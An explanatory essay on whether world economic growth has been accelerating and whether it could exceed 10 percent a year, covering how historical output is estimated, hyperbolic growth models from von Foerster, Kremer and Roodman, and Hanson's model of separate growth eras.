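# Accelerating world economic growth, and whether economies could grow by more than 10 percent a year

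## How growth is measured, and what is known about world output in the distant past

Economic growth is the yearly increase in the quantity of goods and services that people produce. For most of history it was too slow for anyone to notice in a lifetime. World output probably took more than a thousand years to double between 5000 and 1000 BCE, while the doubling that ended in 2019 took nineteen years. This contrast raises the question of whether growth rates themselves have been rising, and if so, in what pattern. It also raises the question of whether the world economy, which now grows by a little over 3 percent a year, could ever grow by more than 10 percent.

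### Output, growth rates and doubling times

The basic measure of output is gross domestic product (GDP). *Global GDP over the long run*, from the statistics site Our World in Data, defines it as the total value added from producing goods and services in a country or region each year. Value added is what a business sells minus what it buys from other businesses, so the flour in a loaf of bread counts only once. Real GDP removes the effect of inflation by valuing every year's output at the prices of one chosen year. If a country produces 100 loaves priced at $1 each one year and 103 loaves priced at $2 each the next, its spending on bread more than doubles, but its real output grows by 3 percent.

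Gross world product (GWP) is the real output of all countries together. To add rupees to euros, statisticians convert both into international dollars, a hypothetical currency that buys the same amount everywhere. The total depends heavily on the base year used for prices. World output in 2019 was about $74 trillion at 1990 prices and about $152 trillion at 2021 prices, so growth rates are safer to compare than totals.

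Growth compounds, so at a growth rate of g a year, output after t years is (1 + g)^t times its starting value, and the doubling time is ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Output after 100 years, as a multiple of the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 693 years | 1.1 |
| 1% | 70 years | 2.7 |
| 3% | 23 years | 19 |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 13,800 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 248 billion |
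| 100% | 1 year | 1.3 × 10^30 |

Over a century, an economy growing by 3 percent a year becomes 19 times as large, while one growing by 10 percent a year becomes nearly 14,000 times as large. Some countries have grown by 10 percent a year for years at a stretch. Researchers usually reserve "explosive growth" for rates of about 30 percent or more. All these rates refer to total output. If output grows by 3 percent and population by 1 percent, income per person grows by about 2 percent.

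### Exponential, super-exponential and hyperbolic growth

Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every century runs 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 over four hundred years. It becomes large, but it grows by the same percentage every century. People often say "exponential" when they mean "accelerating".

In super-exponential growth, the percentage growth rate rises over time, so doubling times shorten. An example is the series 1, 2, 6, 24, 120, again with one figure per century. Output doubles in the first century, triples in the second, quadruples in the third and quintuples in the fourth, but it is still finite at every date.

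Hyperbolic growth is a more extreme kind of super-exponential growth, in which the growth rate rises as a power of size:

growth rate = s × Y^B

Here Y is the size of the economy, s is a constant and B is the scale exponent. When B = 0, the growth rate does not depend on size, so growth is exponential. When B = 1, an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Suppose such an economy starts at size 1, growing at 0.5 percent a year. It reaches 2 after 100 years, 4 after another 50, 8 after another 25 and 16 after another 12½. However many of these doubling times are added together, the total stays below 200 years, so the formula gives infinite output at year 200. The same thing happens eventually for any B above zero, because each doubling time is shorter than the one before by the fixed factor 2^B. Starting from size Y₀, the formula reaches infinity after 1 / (s × B × Y₀^B) years. No real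 economy can produce infinite output, so the formula must fail before that date.

A logarithmic chart makes the differences visible. Each equal step up its vertical axis multiplies output by the same factor, as from $1 billion to $10 billion to $100 billion. Exponential growth appears as a straight line whose slope gives the growth rate. Super-exponential growth bends upward, and hyperbolic growth bends until it is vertical at the end date. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) straightened the hyperbolic curve by also rescaling the horizontal axis, so that 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years before the end date are equally spaced. This rescaling is legitimate, but it gives the 9,000 years at the left of the chart as much width as the 90 years at the right, and the analyst has to pick an end date before drawing anything.

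### Inputs, returns to scale and the Malthusian economy

Economists explain output by its inputs: labour, capital (machines and buildings), land and other natural resources, and technology (the stock of useful know-how). An input is accumulable if people can increase its stock by investing output in it. Machines are accumulable because factories can make more of them, but land mostly is not.

Returns to scale describe how much output rises when all inputs rise together. Adding a second farm with the same land, workers and tools as the first doubles the harvest, which is an example of constant returns to scale. If only the workers and tools double, the harvest less than doubles, and the shortfall is larger the more production depends on land. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020), a paper from the research funder Open Philanthropy, includes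 an illustrative model in which doubling everything except land and technology multiplies output by about 1.87.

Know-how is different because any number of farms can use the same idea at once, so a second farm does not have to reinvent the plough. If doubling workers, tools and land doubles output, then doubling them and also using better technology to double what each yields quadruples output. Economists call this increasing returns, and it is the usual theoretical reason for expecting a larger economy to grow faster.

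For most of history, though, growth did not make people richer. The English economist Thomas Malthus gave the standard explanation. Suppose a village of 100 people has a harvest that just keeps them alive, and better seed raises the harvest by a fifth. For a while everyone eats well and more children survive. A few generations later there are 120 people, each eating as much as the villagers did before the better seed. Output has risen by 20 percent, but income per person has not changed. In a Malthusian economy like this, people are an accumulable input, because more output feeds more people, who produce more output. Most people lived barely above subsistence until about 1800, as Roodman notes, so the growth of world output before then was mostly population growth. The same fact makes it possible to estimate ancient output.

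### How the long series are built

Nobody kept national accounts in 1000 BCE. For distant dates scholars estimate the number of people, estimate income per person and multiply.

The usual population figures for the period before 10,000 BCE come from a 1960 article by the ecologist Edward Deevey, who put the human population at 125,000 in one million BCE, 1 million in 300,000 BCE and 3.34 million in 25,000 BCE. Deevey multiplied an assumed population density by an assumed inhabited area. For 300,000 BCE, he used 0.012 people per square kilometre over 85 million square kilometres. Newer estimates are not necessarily better. Roodman found a multiplication error in a 1984 calculation that gave half a million people, when its assumptions implied 9.65 million.

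For population figures from 10,000 BCE onward, most researchers rely on Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978). These estimates draw on ancient censuses, including those of Rome and China, and on how many people a given kind of farming could support. McEvedy and Jones wrote of their own figures, "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Rival estimates of world population rarely differ by more than 30 percent, but researchers copied and adjusted one another's figures. As De Long's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* (1998) points out, the agreement does not show that the estimates are correct. The margins in HYDE, a historical database that climate modellers use, are a better guide to the uncertainty. They are 1 percent either way for 2000, 5 percent for 1900, 25 percent for 1700, 75 percent for the year 1 and 100 percent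 for 10,000 BCE.

Income per person is harder to estimate. Nearly all the global figures derive from the work of the economic historian Angus Maddison, whose *The World Economy* covers the past two thousand years. Before 1820, Maddison gave world totals only for the years 1, 1000, 1500, 1600 and 1700, and some of these rest on little more than judgment. One version assumed that between 1500 and 1820 income per person did not grow in Asia and Africa, grew by 0.1 percent a year in Latin America and Eastern Europe, and grew by 0.2 percent a year in Western Europe. Maddison set bare subsistence at $400 a year in 1990 prices. His population figures are not independent of McEvedy and Jones, on whom he drew heavily for every date before 1500, according to *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a research note accompanying William MacAskill's book *What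 We Owe the Future*.

De Long, an economist at Berkeley, extended the output series back to one million BCE by making a bolder assumption. From the early nineteenth century until about the Second World War, world population grew faster when world income was higher, and each extra percentage point of annual population growth went with about $1,165 more income per person. De Long read this as a Malthusian relationship, assumed that it had always held, and used it to estimate earlier incomes from population growth. The estimates are higher for periods when population grew quickly, and about $340 per person when growth was close to zero, as in the Stone Age (leaving out De Long's separate allowance for new kinds of goods).

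Roodman pointed out that the relationship comes from the period when the world was escaping Malthusian conditions, but De Long applied it to the long ages when the world was still in them. Roodman also compared the results with figures that Maddison published later. Maddison estimated that average income fell from $467 in the year 1 to $453 in 1000, then rose to $566 by 1500. De Long's method gave nearly the reverse, with a marked rise from $404 to $494 over the first thousand years and then a small one to $512 by 1500.

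Roodman's own series uses Maddison's figures as fixed points, sets income at $400 in 10,000 BCE, and fills the gaps before 1500 by assuming that income rose and fell with population. As a result, average income in the series dips between 1300 and 1400, although historians think that survivors of the Black Death in Europe earned more because labour had become scarce.

Very little of the record of world output was measured directly. The most reliable figures cover the period since 1990, and the World Bank compiles them from national accounts on a comparable basis. Our World in Data extends the series back to 1820 with growth rates from the Maddison Project, whose researchers reconstruct national histories from surviving records, and then to the year 1 with Maddison's own growth rates. A few places have real evidence from well before 1820. In France, wages and prices survive from the late thirteenth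 century, some of them in the building records of Chartres Cathedral. World income before the year 1 is inferred entirely from population and an assumed level of subsistence. Even current GDP is partly estimated. Statisticians often infer the output of services, including most of government, from the labour that goes into them, according to the World Bank notes that Our World in Data reproduces in *GDP growth (annual %)* (2026).

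### World output since 10,000 BCE

The table below uses Roodman's series through 2019. The row for 2025 extends it by the 18 percent growth that the World Bank recorded between 2019 and 2025. Each growth rate is an average over the interval since the row above.

| Year | World output (billions of 1990 dollars) | Average growth per year since previous row | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
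| 10,000 BCE | 1.6 | – | – |
| 5000 BCE | 2.0 | 0.005% | 14,900 years |
| 1000 BCE | 22 | 0.06% | 1,160 years |
| 1 CE | 78 | 0.13% | 550 years |
| 1000 | 120 | 0.04% | 1,630 years |
| 1500 | 274 | 0.17% | 420 years |
| 1700 | 397 | 0.19% | 370 years |
| 1820 | 741 | 0.5% | 130 years |
| 1913 | 2,767 | 1.4% | 49 years |
| 1950 | 5,318 | 1.8% | 39 years |
| 1973 | 16,009 | 4.9% | 14 years |
| 2000 | 36,806 | 3.1% | 22 years |
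| 2019 | 73,640 | 3.7% | 19 years |
| 2025 | about 87,000 | 2.9% | 25 years |

The newest official figures come from the International Monetary Fund's October 2026 outlook. The Fund put world growth at 3.5 percent in 2025 and forecast 3.1 percent for 2026 (ABC News, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*, 2026).

Growth has clearly sped up over the whole period, but not in every interval. It slowed for most of the first millennium CE, and it has not returned to its 1950–73 pace. In *Historical economic growth trends*, the research group AI Impacts found a similar pattern in De Long's data, which start much earlier. Growth rates in those data range over five orders of magnitude, far too widely for any constant rate to fit, but growth has slowed over the past half-century.

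Errors in the old figures hardly affect the broad contrast between ancient and modern growth. Between 10,000 BCE and the year 1, output in the table rises 49-fold, an average of 0.039 percent a year. If true output in 10,000 BCE was ten times higher than Roodman's figure, the average falls to 0.016 percent; if it was ten times lower, the average rises to 0.062 percent. Either way, growth was tiny by modern standards. How growth changed between ancient and modern times is much less certain. In Roodman's series the growth rate roughly quadruples between the first millennium and the period from 1000 to 1500, while in De Long's it rises by a little over half. Both series start from nearly the same population figures, so they differ almost entirely because of their assumptions about income. This uncertainty makes it harder to tell whether growth accelerated smoothly or in jumps, and some critics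 doubt that data of this kind can support a statistical test of the question.

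## The view that world output has followed one accelerating curve

The simplest way to fit the scattered historical data is to suppose that, since the first farmers, the world economy has grown faster as it has become larger. On this view, farming, the industrial revolution and the boom after 1945 are stages of a single process, and the slower growth since 1973 needs a special explanation. One equation describes the whole period, and an ordinary economic argument about ideas explains why it might hold. Extended forward, the equation gives infinite output around the middle of this century.

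### An equation with an end date

The equation first appeared in a paper about population. Fruit flies in a milk bottle multiply more slowly as the bottle fills, because they compete for food. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, argued that people may be different because they can communicate. They cooperate against the hazards of nature, and a larger population may do this better than a small one, so its growth rate could rise with its size. In the notation of later writers, where y is the size of the population or the economy, the equation is

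dy/dt = s × y^(1+B)

Dividing both sides by y gives the growth rate, s × y^B, which is the formula for hyperbolic growth. To solve the equation, look at the quantity y^(−B), which shrinks as y grows. It falls by the same amount, s × B, every year. Anything that falls by a fixed amount each year reaches zero on a definite date, and y^(−B) can be zero only if y is infinite. If t_c is that date, then

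y = [s × B × (t_c − t)]^(−1/B)

Putting this back into the expression for the growth rate makes s cancel:

growth rate = 1 / (B × years remaining)

Suppose B is 0.5. The economy then grows by 2 percent a year a century before the end date, 4 percent with fifty years to go, 10 percent with twenty years to go, and 30 percent with a little under seven years to go. Most of the acceleration comes in the last few decades, so an economy on this path would look unremarkable for nearly all of its history.

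Von Foerster and colleagues collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, dropped those that seemed to repeat one another, and fitted the curve to the rest. They found a B of almost exactly 1, which gave the formula

population = 179 billion / (years remaining)^0.99

The estimates differed from this curve by about 7 percent on average. The calculated end date was 2026.87, or 13 November 2026, give or take five and a half years. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen calling the exact day a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday. The 1960 paper made the more serious claim that, with the evidence of their own times, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

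The date has passed. The table compares the formula's values at the middle of each year with the population figures in Roodman's data set. The last figure comes from TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026).

| Year | Population from the 1960 formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
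| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| 2019 | 24.8 | 7.6 |
| November 2026 | infinite | 8.3 |

For three decades the formula's figures were, if anything, too low. The two columns cross in about 1993, which is also when the formula began to fail according to the historian Alan MacEachern in the article by Gibbs. But the growth rate had peaked much earlier, at 2.1 percent a year in 1968. By 2019 it was about 1 percent, while the formula required 13 percent.

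It would be unfair to treat von Foerster's equation as a failed prophecy. *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (Rocha, 2026) argues that commentators have missed the tongue-in-cheek tone of the original paper, whose real subject was control. Von Foerster and colleagues wanted a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism that would hold population steady by cutting the birth rate to about half its level at the time, or a little over two children per family. World fertility did fall by half, from 4.97 births per woman in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s, although mostly because people chose smaller families. The episode still matters for every later version of the argument, because the curve had fitted nearly two thousand years of data to within a few percent and yet gave no sign that the growth rate would start falling within a decade of publication.

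### From people to ideas to output

Later writers kept the equation and gave it a better economic foundation. They argued that population growth and invention reinforce each other. If each person has some small chance of inventing something useful, a population ten times as large produces about ten times as many inventions. Better tools and crops then raise output. Under Malthusian conditions, the extra output feeds more people, who then have more ideas.

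A feedback loop alone would give only exponential growth, as when bacteria produce more bacteria. The growth rate rises because shared ideas bring increasing returns. Roodman points out that a virus particle can pass a useful mutation only to its descendants. Language, by contrast, lets strangers copy a farmer's discovery, so each person in a large population benefits from more inventions than each person in a small one.

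Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, turned the loop into a short model. Output Y depends on the level of technology A, the population p and a fixed amount of land:

Y = A × p^α

Because land is fixed, α is less than 1. Population adjusts until income per person is back at subsistence. That makes population proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). If land accounts for a third of production, so that 1 − α is one third, then technology that is 1 percent better supports about 3 percent more people. The other half of the model is the supply of ideas. Each person is equally likely to invent something, whatever the size of the population, so technology grows at the rate g × p, where g is research productivity per person. Combining the two halves gives

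growth rate of population = g × p / (1 − α)

This is the 1960 equation with B equal to 1, but derived from assumptions about farming and invention.

Populous countries have often been poor and slow to innovate. Kremer answers this objection by defining the relevant population as everyone who can exchange ideas, even with long delays. Belgium had fewer people than Zaire, but it was rich because its people and institutions could use the whole world's inventions. A second objection is that early discoveries are easier, but Kremer's model can allow for this. If each invention adds a fixed amount to technology, each new one adds a smaller percentage than the last. The growth rate of population then rises with roughly the two-thirds power of population. This is a slower rise than without that assumption, but growth is still hyperbolic.

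Physicists have reached a similar equation by counting combinations. Ten things can form 45 pairs and a hundred can form 4,950, so the number of pairs rises roughly with the square of the number of things. If a fixed share of pairs yields something new, the growth rate is proportional to size. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2025) fits curves of this family to world population since 1000 and world output since 700. The fits correspond to a B of 1 for population and 0.5 for output. This is a reasonable theory of invention, but the paper applies it to population as a theory of births, where it is weak because a person does not have more children merely because there are more potential partners in the world.

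### Kremer's evidence

Kremer tested the model on population figures from one million BCE to 1990. Population growth was about half a percentage point a year faster for each additional billion people. Leaving out everything before 200 BCE hardly changed the result, and three alternative population series showed the same pattern. Kremer also estimated the exponent B, which is zero for exponential growth. The estimate was 1.22 for the period up to 1960, with a standard error of 0.11, and fell to 1.03 when the slower growth after 1970 was included. Different weightings of the data gave values from 0.91 to 1.43, none of them near zero, though Kremer advised taking the estimates "with a grain of salt".

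Part of the acceleration came well before industrialization. In the same figures, population grew by less than 0.001 percent a year between 200,000 and 10,000 BCE, by 0.037 percent from then to the year 1, and by 0.073 percent from the year 1 to 1600. Random errors in the ancient figures would tend to hide the pattern. If scholars have underestimated one early population, a small population appears to have grown quickly over the next interval, which is the reverse of what the model implies. Errors shared across the estimates are more worrying, and so is the coarseness of the evidence, because three averages can show that growth rose but not that it rose smoothly. Kremer's own tests found a break at 1800 when they used data only up to 1960.

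More direct evidence comes from several inhabited regions that were cut off from each other around 10,000 BCE, when melting ice caps raised the seas and flooded the land bridges between them. For thousands of years afterwards, almost no technology passed between these regions. If larger populations produce more ideas, technology should have advanced faster in the larger regions. The table gives Kremer's figures for about 1500, when European ships ended the isolation.

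| Region | Land area (km²) | Population around 1500 | People per km² | Technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 million | 407 million | 4.85 | The most advanced of the five |
| Americas | 38 million | 14 million | 0.36 | Farming, cities, elaborate calendars |
| Australia | 7.7 million | 200,000 | 0.026 | Hunting and gathering, with boomerangs and spear-throwers |
| Tasmania | 68,000 | 1,200–5,000 | 0.018–0.074 | No boomerangs, spear-throwers or bone needles |
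| Flinders Island | 680 | 0 | 0 | The last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off |

The four regions that still had people in 1500 rank in the same order by technology as by land area. The odds of that happening by chance are 1 in 24. This is suggestive, but four or five cases are too few to separate the effect of population from that of other differences between continents. The Old World also had more plants and animals that people could domesticate, which would produce part of the same ranking even if population made no difference. Population densities fit the ranking less well than technology does, since the range for Tasmania includes the figure for Australia. The strongest evidence may be archaeologists' finding that Tasmanians once made bone tools and later lost the skill. A shortage of suitable animals or crops would not explain that loss, whereas a group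 of a few thousand people can easily lose a craft that only a handful of them practise.

### Fitting the curve to output

Population growth has slowed so much that the argument now depends on output, whose growth has slowed less. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, Johansen and Sornette (2001) fitted accelerating curves to population, De Long's figures for world output, and share indices, including a version of the Dow Jones extended back to 1790. They reported that population and the economic series were all consistent with the same end date of 2052, give or take ten years.

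That agreement is less impressive than it sounds. Simple curves fitted without fixing the end date in advance gave 2078 for population and 2067 or 2068 for American share prices, but many other dates fitted almost equally well. Johansen and Sornette narrowed the range by adding oscillations that speed up as the end date approaches, but such extra terms improve the fit to almost any irregular series. The share indices also included inflation. Their interpretation of the curves is more useful. They treated an infinite value in such an equation as the point where the equation stops applying, and took the peak in population growth around 1970 as a sign that the change had already begun.

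Roodman set out to analyse the data with sound statistical methods. The paper dates from June 2020 and uses data up to 2019, but Roodman posted it to the preprint server arXiv only in May 2026. It covers world output, which Roodman considers a better guide than population to a society's capacity to innovate. The main series starts in 10,000 BCE because older figures are very conjectural and technology may have spread quite differently before people had language.

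The main innovation was to build chance into the equation. Plagues and lucky inventions do more than push output off its trend for a while. If growth depends on size, an economy that loses a third of its people also grows more slowly afterwards, and a single bad century delays everything that follows. Ordinary curve fitting ignores this by treating each gap between curve and data as a separate error. It also copes badly with observations that are 5,000 years apart at one end of the series and a decade apart at the other. Roodman instead used the mathematics that economists developed for pricing financial options, in which small random shocks arrive continuously:

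dY = (s × Y^(1+B) + δ × Y) dt + σ × √(Y × Y^(1+B)) dW

The first term is the familiar one, in which output produces more output at an accelerating rate. In the second, δ is the slow rate at which tools wear out and people forget skills. In the last, dW is the random shock and σ sets its size. Roodman chose that form for the shocks partly because it makes the equation solvable, so the equation's estimate of how random history was may be wrong. But his method is more precise than Kremer's. On simulated histories with a known B, its estimates varied less than half as much.

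Using one observation per decade after 1950, Roodman estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Doubling the size of the world economy therefore raises its growth rate by about 47 percent, and the economy has to become 3.5 times as large for its growth rate to double. Roodman could rule out constant exponential growth over the whole 12,000 years because it fitted the data so much worse. Most of the actual history lies near the middle of the range of histories that the fitted equation generates.

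Starting from output in 2019, half of the simulated futures reach infinity by 2047, and the 95 percent range runs sixteen years either side. Changing the data moves these figures less than one might fear:

| Data used | B | Median year of infinite output |
|---|---|---|
| From 10,000 BCE, one observation per decade after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 |
| The same, with old figures adjusted one way within their margins of error | 0.49 | 2050 |
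| The same, with old figures adjusted the other way | 0.62 | 2043 |
| From 10,000 BCE, every year after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 |
| From one million BCE, one observation per decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |

B is much less settled for population. Roodman's method gives 0.56, about half of Kremer's 1.03, and a median date of 2175.

The paper puts the probability that output never becomes infinite at about 10^−69. Its equation allows only two long-run outcomes: output becomes infinite, or it shrinks to nothing, which can happen if it falls so far that losses exceed reinvestment. The equation does not allow steady growth at 3 percent forever. The balance point between the two outcomes is an output of about $70 million a year, and the world economy in 2019 was roughly a million times larger than that. So 10^−69 is the chance, if the equation is right, of a run of shocks bad enough to destroy almost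 the entire economy. It does not account for the chance that the equation is wrong.

### What to make of an infinite result

Roodman does not believe that output will become infinite. He argues that theory suggests acceleration is normal and steady growth is the puzzle, the reverse of how economists usually see it. Standard models produce steady growth because economists assume that some input, such as technology, grows at a constant rate for reasons outside the model. If output contributes to the growth of every input, constant growth almost never occurs.

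In a simulated economy with four such inputs (technology, machines, people and skills), a small difference in starting inputs can determine whether the economy decays or explodes. It slowly decays if it starts with 0.03107 units of each input other than people, but with 0.03117 units it stays almost flat for thousands of years and then explodes around 1800. Even a strong tendency for ideas to become harder to find does not prevent the explosion. Based on United States data since 1930, each 1 percent advance in technology appears to cut the gain from a given research budget by about 3 percent. In Roodman's example, that figure would have to exceed 9 percent to remove the explosive tendency.

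This argument depends on the premise that more output leads to more of every input. That no longer holds for people, because families in richer countries have had fewer children as incomes have risen. The model's explosive tendency depends heavily on the link between output and population, so the theory supports a claim about what would happen if something restored that link better than it supports a forecast for the economy as it is.

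The equation gives an impossible answer, infinite output, partly because it treats growth as continuous, with every gain reinvested at once. Real economies grow in steps, since it takes time to build a factory or train an engineer. Bellina and colleagues show that an equation of this kind never reaches infinity if it advances in steps, however fast it grows. Output would still become enormous, though, so this change does little to make the forecast more plausible. Roodman gives two more important reasons. The model keeps rates of investment fixed, whereas people would change their behaviour as circumstances changed. It also ignores the limited energy that reaches the Earth's surface from the sun and the planet's interior.

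To see what a physical limit could do, Roodman added a stock of natural resources that renews slowly and shrinks as the economy uses it. The simulated economy still takes off, but the takeoff exhausts the resources and output falls to zero. Roodman therefore takes the infinity as a sign of instability. Output may rise enormously, most plausibly because of artificial intelligence, or it may collapse. On this reading, the long record casts doubt on the usual assumption that world growth will settle at 2.5 percent a year or less for the rest of the century.

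### How recent growth compares with the curve

The fitted equation predicts a growth rate for any level of output, so readers can compare its predictions with later growth. The middle column below applies Roodman's estimates, without the random shocks, to output at the start of each period. Because the predicted rate rises with output, the column slightly understates the growth the equation predicts over the whole period.

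| Period | Growth per year implied at the start | Actual average growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1000 | 0.16% | 0.04% |
| 1000–1500 | 0.20% | 0.17% |
| 1500–1700 | 0.32% | 0.19% |
| 1700–1820 | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| 1820–1870 | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| 1870–1913 | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| 1913–1950 | 1.2% | 1.8% |
| 1950–1973 | 1.7% | 4.9% |
| 1973–2000 | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| 2000–2019 | 4.9% | 3.7% |
| 2019–2025 | 7.1% | 2.9% |

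At the 2025 level of output, the curve implies growth of nearly 8 percent a year, more than twice the actual rate. The pandemic explains some of the weak growth after 2019, but growth was already below the curve's rate in the two decades before it.

The curve's growth rate rises with the size of the economy, so each year of ordinary growth widens the gap between predicted and actual growth and pushes the end date back. Fitted to data up to 2000, Roodman's model gives a median end date of 2031, which was 31 years away. Fitted to data up to 2019, it gives 2047, which was still 28 years away. A rough correction is to start from the world's actual growth rate. With B at 0.55 and growth at 3 percent, the formula puts the end date about sixty years away, in the mid-2080s, and the first year of 10 percent growth in the late 2060s. Even this assumes that growth starts to accelerate again now, though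 it has not done so for half a century.

The errors also come in runs. Growth was below the curve for most of the period before 1700, above it from 1700 to 1973 and below it since 2000. If history were one curve disturbed by independent shocks, the errors would be more mixed. Roodman found the same problem when he used a stricter test, fitting the model only to earlier data and then measuring how unusual the next observation was. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was each time above the 90th percentile of the simulated histories, and the four observations since 1990 were all low. Roodman concluded that nineteenth-century growth probably did break with the past.

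Work on population raises a similar doubt. In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko re-examined the 1960 claim with figures from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found that population growth was close to exponential at first, at about 0.03 percent a year, and became hyperbolic only around 1700. The researcher Ben Garfinkel has made a related criticism of the economic data, to which Roodman has replied. If the smooth curve describes only the last few centuries, earlier growth could equally have been steady for long stretches, with abrupt changes of pace between them.

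## The view that history consists of a few separate growth eras

Many historians divide the economic past into stages of hunting and gathering, then farming, then industry, each with its own pace of growth. On this view the growth rate stayed roughly level for thousands of years, rose within a few centuries and levelled off again, rather than rising gradually as the economy became larger. A hyperbolic curve could still pass close to the data, as a ramp can pass close to the steps of a staircase, but it would predict future growth poorly.

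### Hanson's equation for hunting, farming and industry

The economist Robin Hanson put this view in mathematical form in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000). He took De Long's series for world output and replaced its oldest population figures with newer estimates of about 10,000 people in two million BCE and half a million in 750,000 BCE.

The idea is like holding a large savings account that pays almost no interest and a tiny one that pays a lot. For years the total grows at the rate of the large account. Then the small account overtakes it, and the total grows at the higher rate, although neither interest rate has changed. Hanson first modelled world output as a plain sum of this kind. The model needed four terms to fit well, and one, with a doubling time of 58 years, matched no recognised era. That term seemed to be needed only because a plain sum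 cannot reproduce a slow changeover.

Hanson therefore joined the eras with a more flexible formula:

output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x is the old way of producing, y is the new one, and a sets how sharp the transition is. The growth rate of output is an average of the growth rates of x and y, weighted by x^a and y^a. Suppose y is still only a hundredth of x. With a at 2.4, y has a weight of about 0.002 percent, so nobody would notice it. With a at 0.094, it has a weight of 39 percent. Three eras are then enough:

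| Era | Doubling time | Growth per year | Largest term from | Speed-up over previous era | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 0.0003% | 2 million BCE | – | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 0.08% | 4856 BCE | about 250 times | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 11.6% | 2020 | about 145 times | 0.094 |

Farming and hunting competed for the same land and labour, which may explain why the transition from hunting to farming was sharp. Industry and farming helped each other, since better farming freed workers for factories and factories made better farm tools. Hanson suggested that faster growth did not begin earlier because each new kind of growth may require an economy of a certain size, density or level of technology. A new kind of growth can also exist on a small scale long before it shows up in total output. For example, the number of scientific journals has doubled about every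 15 years since 1750, when world output took around a century to double.

The industrial era's own growth rate in this model is above 10 percent a year, which the world economy has never reached. Hanson attributes this to an unfinished transition. At the 2020 crossover, the formula gives growth halfway between the old and new rates, or about 5.7 percent a year, and growth would pass 10 percent only around 2200. Measured growth has been about 3 percent. Part of the gap comes from De Long's allowance for new kinds of goods, which makes output grow 37-fold in the twentieth century, about twice as much as in Roodman's series. But that allowance adds only about 0.7 percentage points a year, so the recent slowdown fits poorly with Hanson's model as well as with the hyperbolic curve.

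Hanson's three-era formula had an average error of 1.7 percent, against 10 percent for the best simple hyperbola. The comparison favors Hanson's formula because it has eight adjustable numbers and the hyperbola has at most three. Roodman's deeper objection is that in a sum of exponentials, every economic revolution was already under way among our ape-like ancestors and took a long time to become visible. In Hanson's plain sum, the industrial term halves every 15 years going back in time, so in the year 1 it is worth about 10^−26 dollars. The equation describes when the eras occurred but doesn't explain how one leads to the next.

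### Extrapolating to a fourth era

Hanson then asked how fast the economy would grow in a new era if the speed-up over industry matched those between earlier eras. To get a third speed-up for comparison, he added the evolution of animal brains, whose maximum size doubled about every 34 million years before humans appeared. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by each of the three speed-ups gives new doubling times of 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks. Even at the slowest of these rates, output would multiply about seven million times in a year.

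Very little evidence supports this simple calculation. Three eras contain only two transitions, and the similarity of their ratios could easily be a coincidence. Adding brain size does not help much, because it is not a measure of output. The hunting era's doubling time follows almost entirely from a few population guesses. Growth from 10,000 people to half a million in 1.25 million years is one doubling every 221,000 years. The result also depends on how the eras are joined. Hanson's plain sum fits nearly as well, and its next doubling time could be anything from 18 days to four years. Doubling in four years means growing 19 percent a year, which would be extraordinary but far slower than doubling in 18 days.

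The date of the next era is no more certain. By 2000 the industrial era had multiplied output by more than either earlier era had, so on the three-era model the next one should have begun in 1976 or 1996. A different assumption about what stays the same between eras gives 2067, 2075 or 2120. Hanson also tested the models on data that stopped at 1900. The plain sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the 37-fold rise in De Long's figures, while the three-era formula predicted only 22-fold. The plain sum's result is respectable for a forecast within an era. But industry was well established by 1900, so the test doesn't show whether anyone could forecast a new era.

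In the abstract of a later version, Hanson wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days within the next century. He has since named artificial intelligence as the most likely cause, in a passage that *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes. In *A note on historical economic growth*, on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky accepts the extrapolation as a reasonable best guess but sees no strong reason why eras should follow any regular pattern.

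### What the old figures can show

Deciding whether growth accelerated smoothly or in a few separate jumps requires knowing how it changed between the arrival of farming and about 1700. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Garfinkel argued that nobody knows this. He traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE back to a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. The research note for *What We Owe the Future* adds that McEvedy and Jones based their estimate for still earlier times partly on how densely gorillas live today. When the demographer John Durand graded another well-known set of estimates from A to D, no figure before 1750 scored above C, except for China. Most scored D, which meant that their author had assumed a growth rate and calculated the population from it, so these figures cannot be evidence about how growth rates changed.

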